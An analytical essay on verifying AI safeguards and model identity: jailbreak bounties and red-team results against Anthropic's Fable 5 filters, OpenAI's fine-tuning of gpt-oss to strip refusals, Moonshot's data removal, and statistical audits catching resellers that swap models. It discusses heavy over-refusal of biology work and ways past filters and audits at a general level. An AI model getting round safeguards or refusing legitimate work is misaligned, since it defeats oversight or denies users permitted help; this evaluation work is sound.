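| System | Added computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious breaks per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
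| One filter for both sides | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and hard to dispute. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the last figure rests on a single serious break in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours. At the old system's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 breaks on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. Participants in the bounty on the two-stage version found no jailbreak that got full answers to every question, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

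Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 per cent in the 2025 study to 0.05 per cent. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, refusals fell by about a third from the old design, and the two intermediate versions refused slightly fewer harmless queries than the final one.

### What a small error rate costs

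If Claude received 10 million harmless requests a day, a false-refusal rate of 0.05 per cent would block 5,000 of them. A rate of 0.38 per cent would block 38,000, 1.74 per cent would block 174,000, and the prototype's 44 per cent would have blocked 4.4 million.

Dangerous requests are rare, so most of what even a good filter blocks is harmless. Suppose a filter receives 10 million harmless requests and 100 dangerous ones, and catches 95 of the dangerous ones. With a false-refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, it blocks about 53 harmless requests for every dangerous one. At 0.38 per cent, it blocks 400. A company might reasonably accept either ratio to stop a biological weapon, but not to stop petty fraud.

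The overall rate also doesn't show which users are most affected. Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. The hidden limit on AI research that Anthropic briefly built into Fable 5 is a more extreme case. Willison quoted the company's estimate that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations, which makes the overall rate almost irrelevant to people at those organisations.

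Anthropic openly and heavily favoured caution when it released Fable 5 in June 2026, deliberately setting its filters to catch some requests that were probably harmless. It calls this zone a safety margin, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that under 5 per cent of sessions triggered a safeguard on average. In those sessions, a weaker Claude model usually answers instead, which is less disruptive for the user than a flat refusal.

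The filters affected biologists most. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), because the company thought the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months. In August it rewrote the rules with advice from outside experts, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not, so Fable 5 remains unusable for professional drug development. Better filters cannot stop all dangerous requests without also blocking some legitimate work, because the two sometimes look the same. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

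### The Amazon finding

Anthropic modelled Fable 5's cyber filters on the weapons filters. Within days of the model's release, researchers at Amazon found a way around the cyber filters. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone until 1 July.

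Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was minor. Its own tests showed that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags ordinary coding and debugging more often. By Anthropic's account, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

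The government and the company were judging the same event by different standards. The filter did fail, but Anthropic says the failure gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it. If the first score is zero, the rating stops there, however badly the filter failed. This makes sense as a measure of danger, but it is a poor measure of whether the filter works as described, because the result depends on what other models can do at the time.

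### What contractors and governments add

In one of Anthropic's internal tests of Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, the filters caught essentially every harmful cyber request in a fixed set of examples. Such a result cannot show how the filters handle attacks that nobody at the company has thought of.

Contractors run some of the outside tests. According to Anthropic's system card, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete exploit from the model alone. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it considered usable as a weapon. Gray Swan, which wrote its own tasks, ran an automated attacker on 200 questions and obtained useful information on two, both of which also had legitimate uses.

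Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that its policy allowed all the requests, although four of the sessions ended in a working exploit after a second, weaker model had supplied key parts. That conclusion may well be right, but readers have to trust Anthropic at each step, because it wrote the policy, hired the testers, ruled on their findings and published the results.

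In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested three Claude models with their own automated attacks, using 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories. They counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. In initial results for two of the models, the strongest attack succeeded on 11.5 per cent of the aims with Opus 4.8 and 6.1 per cent with Fable 5. These rates cover many kinds of harm besides weapons and hacking, so they measure Fable 5's safeguards as a whole. They are also harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account than anything its contractors found.

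Government institutes get much deeper access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements that gave testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute unreleased filters, versions of Claude with and without protection, internal documents, lists of known weaknesses, and the filters' real-time scores. The testers found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to redesign the system rather than patch it. No public bounty is known to have led to such a redesign. Anthropic values bounties for the number and variety of reports, and the institutes for finding subtle problems that require expertise and weeks of familiarity with the system.

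The drawback of this access is that the public learns little about any one product. The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 models since November 2023, but until its first trends report it had shared the results mainly inside government and with the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute publishes overall trends. Davies, who works on safeguards there, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months, though they eventually broke every system they tested.

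A fortyfold increase is real progress, and Davies attributes it to engineering effort, since more capable models were hardly any harder to break. But seven hours is about one working day for an expert. The figure is also not comparable to the 3,700 hours of the public challenge, which is the combined time of 339 people of very different skill, most of whom did not come close to finishing.

### What a public challenge can verify

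Prize challenges have a great advantage over a company's internal tests because the participants want the safeguard to fail. Anthropic also deserves credit for publishing the failure. The February challenge is good evidence that one set of filters, covering one subject on one model, withstood attacks from many participants for five days and then failed.

The results of this event are harder to turn into an estimate of real-world safety. Some conditions favoured the attackers. They could use an automated grader to check whether an answer was good enough, while a novice building a weapon could find out only by trying it. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, when it could normally have updated them or investigated suspicious accounts. Other conditions favoured the filters. The event was short, Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day, and a person with a valuable jailbreak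 might rather keep it than give it up for $20,000.

A larger difficulty is that the configuration keeps moving. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026, and within five months Anthropic had made at least these changes:

- On 1 July it added the new cyber filter, which blocked more.
- On 7 August it introduced the new biology rules, which blocked much less.
- On 1 September it released Fable 5.1, whose filters let any user search source code for vulnerabilities.
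- On 9 November it released Fable 5.2.

Each change may have improved the system, but a result from June describes a version that no longer exists, and outsiders cannot easily confirm which version they are using.

Protection varies between customers, so one test result can't cover them all. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Protection also varies among other customers. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its filters, the model responded harmlessly to 99.5 per cent of harmful requests with the claude.ai system prompt, and to 94.7 per cent through the API with no system prompt. The failure rate was therefore about eleven times higher in the setup a business gets if it writes no instructions of its own.

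Anthropic could publish exactly which filters it runs, where, and with what thresholds, but it says this would help attackers. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their method for the same reason. There is good evidence for this concern. Anthropic found that government testers discovered weaknesses faster once they could see the filters' scores, and criminals would presumably benefit too.

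The argument does not apply to every detail, though. Anthropic has published the general design, including the weights in the final score, and it described the architecture to participants in the first bounty. An attacker would gain little from a dated list of the products each filter covers, or from the name of the outside tester who last examined it. A company can still disclose details that are dangerous to publish to a few trusted people, as the agreements with the institutes show.

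Since July 2026 Anthropic has also run a standing programme through the bounty platform HackerOne, where researchers can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. This partly answers the complaint about old configurations, because participants attack the product customers use. Anthropic still decides what counts as a jailbreak. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that when a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5, the company examined the examples and replied that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest was general information from public sources. Anthropic added that a review of recent usage records, which only it has, found no sign of anyone getting past the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

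## Models with public weights: gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In June 2026 Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 for everyone because customers reached it only through services the company controlled. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot recall it, make anyone run a filter in front of it, or stop anyone from retraining it.

In return, outsiders with the hardware can test the model without a contract or the developer's permission. The downloaded file doesn't change, so a tester can say exactly which version they used, and someone else can repeat the test a year later. This holds only for people who run the file themselves, since a hosting company may serve something different under the same name.

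A developer therefore has to do most of its safety work before release. OpenAI and the Beijing company Moonshot AI went about this differently.

### OpenAI retrains its own model

OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Developers of earlier open models estimated the potential for harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this refusal rate describes only the model as released. Later fine-tuning can weaken refusal training, sometimes even when the person doing it means no harm.

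Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing, then others to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking. They described the method only in general terms and did not release the retrained weights.

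Retraining easily cut the refusal rate to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it declined to answer, while the retrained model beat the human experts' score of about 20 per cent. The released model's refusal rate would therefore have been a very poor guide to what a determined person could get out of gpt-oss.

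The biology training also helped, though the model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four in-house biology tests and lower on the other three. On four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. The comparison matters because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety policy for models that can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

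The hacking training achieved little. The released model had never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. No version got through any of the simulated networks without hints. On professional-level hacking puzzles, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts for a 75 per cent success rate. That many attempts might be acceptable to someone searching source code in private, but they would probably expose an intruder on a live system.

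These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models they used for comparison, so the comparison overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. But they used fairly little training data and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get further. They also relied heavily on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what is already available. They acknowledge that a series of releases could each add very little risk but together reach a dangerous level.

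### What the reviewers could judge

OpenAI asked outside experts to review its method but not to repeat the experiments because, it says, the retraining took too many resources to be worth duplicating. One reviewer was METR, the research organisation that later tested Anthropic's internal monitoring. METR (2025) says it received an early draft of the study, details of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, and then met with the researchers.

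OpenAI would consider only recommendations from the review that improved the tests, concerned catastrophic risk and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI published a list of which it had followed and which it had not, with reasons. It counted nine as adopted, though METR's own table adds up to eight. The changes were useful. For instance, OpenAI corrected a biology test that had overestimated the models' performance and reran it on all of them.

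METR considered six of its recommendations urgent and counted five as implemented. In the sixth, it asked for clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached the High level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for setting them in advance. METR could therefore judge whether OpenAI had measured the model sensibly, but not whether the result was safely below the High level.

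The review was also done under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's text. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it had to remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study that it had used in discussing how OpenAI responded on the thresholds.

Even so, OpenAI published more about this decision than it did about the GPT-4o update four months earlier. Anyone can now retrain gpt-oss to try to prove the company wrong, although few independent researchers have millions of dollars to spend on it.

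### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement-learning tasks, while trying to preserve general coding skill. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

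Moonshot also trained a similar version without the cuts and compared the two on an in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports these scores alongside Moonshot's figures for two other open models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival Chinese model | 85.7% |
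| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. They also moved the model's score from above DeepSeek's to below it, which fits Moonshot's stated aim. But without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have scored about 57 points higher than K3. The cuts removed only a sixth of that gain, so K3.1 Pro is still a far better hacking tool than K3.

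Two days after the announcement, Maier (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until the weights appeared. Now that the weights are public, outsiders can measure the released model. They still cannot check the drop from 90.5 to 81 per cent that Moonshot reported, because they do not have the version without the cuts.

### How well data removal holds up

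Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place and teaches the model not to use it. If a model has never learned something, an attacker has to teach it that knowledge, which should take more work than undoing refusal training.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered text relevant to biological threats out of the data before pretraining. Their models resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, apparently more than earlier studies had tried. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it weakened the other safeguards they tested. The filtered models held up best against every attack but one. Attacks that interfere with a model's internal activity were surprisingly effective in one test format, and combining filtering with other safeguards gave stronger protection.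 An attacker with the budget that Wallace and colleagues imagined could probably train on well over 300 million tokens.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, and found no substantial difference in biology. Halving a dataset is a much milder measure than filtering out a subject, so this result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*. But when a developer states that it "filtered" or "reduced" dangerous data, readers can infer little about the effect unless the developer also provides a test result.

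There are two reasons to expect less from Moonshot's version. Maier says K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in post-training. If that is right, the cuts came too late to remove what K3 learned about hacking during pretraining. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept, whereas building a biological weapon depends more on specialist knowledge that a filter can remove. Moonshot's scores also don't measure how much retraining an attacker would need to recover the lost 9.5 points.

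### Testing without an invitation

METR's public list of model evaluations labels those of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships. Three reports from 2025, on models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, carry the note "No company involvement".

CAISI, the US government institute that has also tested Anthropic's filters, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on mathematics, coding and hacking. CAISI also gave the model a "CCP alignment score" for how closely its answers matched the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, a test that a developer would be unlikely to commission.

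In July 2026 CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a week after its launch and a few days before the weights were due to be released. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested the model on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 recent flaws in software that powers the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading US models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

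The institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. Irregular, a security company, also found K3 substantially more reliable over long attacks than the open models it had previously tested.

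Anyone can now run ExploitBench on K3, but outsiders cannot reproduce the US average of 76.2 per cent. The institutes tested the US models with their safeguards disabled, and Shen (2026) notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that they did not name those models. The public versions have their safeguards switched on, so the difference in what an ordinary attacker could use is probably smaller than the difference in scores.

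In December, about a month after K3.1 Pro's weights were released, AISI independently tested the model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the hardest network. According to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026), AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards but ran K3.1 Pro as released, which refused nothing. Three in ten attempts succeeded, at a cost of about $42 per success.

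The test supports Moonshot's account in two respects. K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than K3, and it probably trails the best closed models, since Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's strongest. The test could not show whether removing the data had made the model less capable. Even without that data, K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too risky to sell without vetting buyers.

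AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It thinks this gap has roughly held. If so, the filters on a closed model keep a given level of hacking skill from the general public for about half a year. That gives defenders some time to fix their software, but AISI warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models, according to The Decoder, an AI news site.

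Even when a model's weights are public, test results depend on how the tester runs it. Agarwal (2026), of the little-known group Anzen Research, tested K3 on Moonshot's own service, with its filter and step-by-step reasoning on, and on another company's servers with neither. The results differed enough for Agarwal to warn against basing policy on a single score. Because both settings changed at once, the effect of the filter can't be separated from that of the reasoning.

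### Objections from China and the case for openness

Chinese critics have questioned the motives behind American assessments. In September 2026 the website Huxiu carried *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In an introduction, the editors of the journal *Wenhua Zongheng* argue that the supposed security threats ultimately serve to lobby the American state into suppressing China. They were criticizing the think tank, not CAISI, but the think tank wanted the US Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, to publish a national-security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release.

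The editors raise a fair objection to how officials choose what to test and what they do with the results. The objection is weaker against the K3 figures themselves, because Moonshot can also run ExploitBench and the main finding was that K3 lagged well behind. It is stronger when evaluators rely on private tests that nobody else can run. A 72-hour deadline would also encourage superficial assessments. The institutes spent a week on K3 and still based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on one benchmark.

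Moonshot defends open weights on security grounds, arguing that they help more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that get little attention. AISI also credits open models with benefits such as private hosting and some kinds of safety research.

These benefits are hard to weigh against the misuse because nobody can see most of the use. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The committee also warned that the models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Anthropic can search its usage records for signs of Fable 5 misuse, but Moonshot has no such records for copies of K3.1 Pro running on other people's computers.

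## Checking which model an online service is running

Most people use a model through an endpoint and know only the name the provider gives it. In two cases in 2025, a test result was accurate but did not describe what users were getting.

In April 2025 Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and entered a version of it in LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote on chatbots' answers. That version came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But Meta had tuned it to appeal to voters, and nobody could download it. The Decoder (2025) reported that LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, in which Meta's entry gave longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

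LMArena did not forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled this one "experimental". But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that readers were not told the score did not apply to the public model. LMArena wrote in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have been clearer, and it changed its rules. It then ranked the unmodified Maverick, which placed below months-old rivals, according to Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick*.

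In the other episode, which involved no special version, users began complaining in August 2025 that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three infrastructure faults. From 5 August, the company sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests until a routine change on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, sometimes made the system drop the most probable next word.

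Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms varied by platform. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. On Google's cloud service, the fault affected fewer than 0.0004 per cent of requests, so a tester there would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

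Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September, according to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025). The company says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Users cannot check this. An expert who inspected the weights would not have found these faults, because they were elsewhere in the system.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A tester with a trusted copy of the model can compare the copy's answers with the endpoint's. Because answers vary between runs, the comparison has to be statistical. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) proposed collecting several answers from each to the same prompts. Their test measures how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If the endpoint's answers match the copy's much less often than the copy's answers match each other, the endpoint is probably not running an identical model.

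The test typically detected an alteration 77 per cent of the time when given about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues ran it on 31 endpoints through which companies sold access to Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven of the endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released.

A difference between a service's outputs and the reference model's does not prove that anyone cheated. The company may have compressed the weights to save money, added a hidden watermark to the text or made a mistake in its settings. Even harmless settings can cause a test to flag a service. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave honest endpoints various system prompts and settings, and the model-equality test flagged them in 29 of 30 trials. They were promoting a rival method, but the problem is real because providers rarely document such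 choices.

### How API-TAIL works

In October 2026, TokenRhythm Technologies published *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a test that is meant to ignore harmless settings and still catch a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor needs the weights of the model that the provider claims to run, but only one answer to each prompt.

The auditor feeds each returned answer through a local copy of the named model, which gives the probability of every token in its place. The surprise of a token, s, is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high values. The model also implies an expected surprise, H, at each position, which is low when the next word is almost certain and high when many would do. The actual surprise varies around H with a variance, σ². The score of an answer adds these up over all its tokens:

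z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

The score is how many standard deviations more surprising the answer is than the named model's own answers normally are. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, each with an expected surprise of 1.0 and a variance of 1. If the actual surprise averages 1.4 per token, the score is (140 − 100) / √100, or 4.

The provider's temperature setting complicates this. A higher temperature makes a model pick less likely words more often, so the whole batch of answers looks more surprising. The auditor therefore recalculates the scores at 151 temperatures, from 0.30 to 1.80, and uses the temperature at which their sum is closest to zero. This removes a shift that affects every answer, while answers from a different model should still stand out.

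The auditor then counts the answers that remain unusual:

K = the number of answers with z > 3

If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, only about one honest answer in 740 would score above 3. Answers from real providers score above 3 more often, because providers also add default system prompts or penalise repeated words. To allow for this, the auditor runs the local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulates many honest audits of each. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that no more than 5 per cent of these audits exceed. The highest of these counts is the threshold, and the auditor flags an endpoint only if K exceeds it.

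For 200 answers, the thresholds were between 5 and 8. If a provider diverts 10 per cent of requests, about 20 of the 200 answers will come from the substitute. With a threshold of 7, at least eight answers have to score above 3, so roughly two in five of the substitute's answers need to score that high.

### What API-TAIL caught and missed

Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints that they considered honest, 17 serving the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B-it. In simulated audits of 200 requests, the highest false-alarm rate for any endpoint was 6.9 per cent. They then simulated cheating by mixing in real answers from other models. The table gives the share of audits that detected the cheating when 10 per cent of the answers came from a substitute model. Short answers had up to 30 tokens and long ones up to 400.

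| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
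| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test almost always detected an unrelated model. It was least reliable at detecting Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the model it was checking for. When this substitute's long answers came from the developer's own platform, the test detected at most 7 per cent of cases, even when a quarter of 400 requests were diverted to the substitute. It detected the same substitute much more often when another provider ran it, so the result presumably depends on how a company runs a model as well as on which model it is.

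This test is worst at finding switches such as one from a new release to the previous one. An ordinary user might barely notice that switch, but it matters if a developer has tested only the new release for safety.

The false-alarm figures are also uncertain because Mei and colleagues judged whether an endpoint was honest from its documentation and a short test, so they could have counted a provider that cheated discreetly as honest. They set aside ten endpoints that used heavily compressed weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. One of these, which openly documents its added prompt, failed 79 per cent of audits on short answers and 99 per cent on long ones. A flagged provider may therefore be running the right model with extra instructions.

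The company also reports that rival tests, including the one from Gao and colleagues, caught nothing when it calibrated them to tolerate the same range of settings. It adapted those tests itself, so this comparison deserves less weight than the results for its own test. An audit incurs under 16 cents in charges and also needs two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

A test with a false-alarm rate of 6.9 per cent can produce more false accusations than correct ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 endpoints run a model other than the one advertised, and the test catches all of them. If it also wrongly flags 6.9 per cent of the other 950, or about 66 endpoints, only 43 per cent of the flagged endpoints are running the wrong model.

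This calculation applies the worst rate to every honest endpoint. Most of the 26 had rates below 0.5 per cent, and at that rate about 91 per cent of the flags would be correct. An auditor could also repeat the test with new prompts before accusing a provider. If the errors were independent, a second audit would again flag about five of the 66 honest endpoints. But an unusual system prompt would probably cause a false flag in both audits, so the auditor should also ask the provider for an explanation.

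### Resellers

Resellers sell access to several developers' models through one account, often at a discount, and some serve countries where the developers do not sell. They have a motive to substitute cheaper models, and a customer who pays for an expensive model cannot see which one is running.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services had appeared in 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the resellers with LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model from its answers to a set of questions. Eleven of the endpoints did not match the model they advertised. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

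The tool flagged nearly half of the endpoints, but a flag does not necessarily indicate cheating. In four of the eleven cases the tool identified a larger or newer model than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, and a dishonest seller would have little reason to make that substitution. The tool's reliability is also uncertain. It had a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent in a controlled trial by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, but it wrongly flagged five of 16 honest endpoints when Fang and colleagues tried it.

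An endpoint can also pass this test but perform badly. All three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash had the right fingerprint but answered about 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent for Google's own service. The study could not determine why. A researcher using one of these endpoints might have published a very misleading result about Gemini.

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial resellers with their own classifier. It recognised 97 per cent of answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5, but only 13 per cent from one reseller and over 90 per cent from each of four others. Customers can also be overcharged for the right model. Most bills for GPT-4o were correct, but one reseller charged 63 per cent more than its published prices implied,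 even though 90 per cent of its answers looked like GPT-4o.

The weights of GPT-5 and Claude are secret, so API-TAIL can't check endpoints advertised as running them. Fang and colleagues designed KBF for such cases. It compares a reseller with the developer's official endpoint by asking both for obscure numerical facts. Different models tend to give the same answers about well-known facts, and a model answers inconsistently if a fact is too obscure. Between these extremes, a model often gives the same answer every time while other models give different ones. A wrong answer that the model always repeats is just as useful for identifying it as a correct one.

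The auditor collects questions that the official endpoint answers consistently, then asks them again to measure how often the answers change. For Claude Opus 4.6, the answers changed on 4.3 per cent of 681 questions. KBF takes a cautious upper estimate of this rate and flags a reseller whose answers differ from the official ones too often to be consistent with that estimate. At one reseller, answers sold as Opus 4.6 differed from the official ones 48 per cent of the time.

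In controlled tests, KBF caught all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense for a seller. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of honest endpoints or in 28 later ones. These 44 results are still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6.6 per cent, so KBF may not raise fewer false alarms than API-TAIL. It is also weaker against partial substitution, catching 95 per cent of cases only when the reseller diverted at least 15 to 55 per cent of requests, depending on the models.

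Fang and colleagues then checked 28 endpoints at six resellers and flagged seven, six of which were advertised as Claude models. Seven resellers offered Claude at two prices. KBF flagged the cheaper version of Opus at five of them and the more expensive version at only one. This pattern is consistent with some sellers cutting costs, but it doesn't show how they did it. Once the auditor has prepared the questions, an audit costs at most 67 cents, even for GPT-6 Astra.

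A sensitive enough test will find differences between almost any two providers, even when they serve the same model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) asked endpoints for random numbers, because each model's answers deviate from true randomness in a distinctive way. They compared 15 pairs of providers serving the same model and found differences in 14. They attribute these to compressed weights and differences in the low-level software, not to a different model.

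A seller that recognises an auditor's questions can send them to the advertised model and all other requests to a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) concluded that users had no software-based method that worked reliably against a determined adversary. Later tests make this kind of cheating harder, API-TAIL by using ordinary prompts and KBF by generating new questions, but they don't rule it out.

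### Why these tests cannot check a closed developer

The model-equality test and API-TAIL need the model's weights. KBF and the random-number test need an endpoint that the auditor trusts, which for a closed model means the developer's own. An auditor can use these two tests to show that a reseller's Claude differs from Anthropic's, but not that Anthropic's Claude is the version described in its system card, because the auditor has no trusted copy of that version to compare it with. If a developer quietly compressed its model, its own endpoint and an honest reseller's would both change, and the two would still match.

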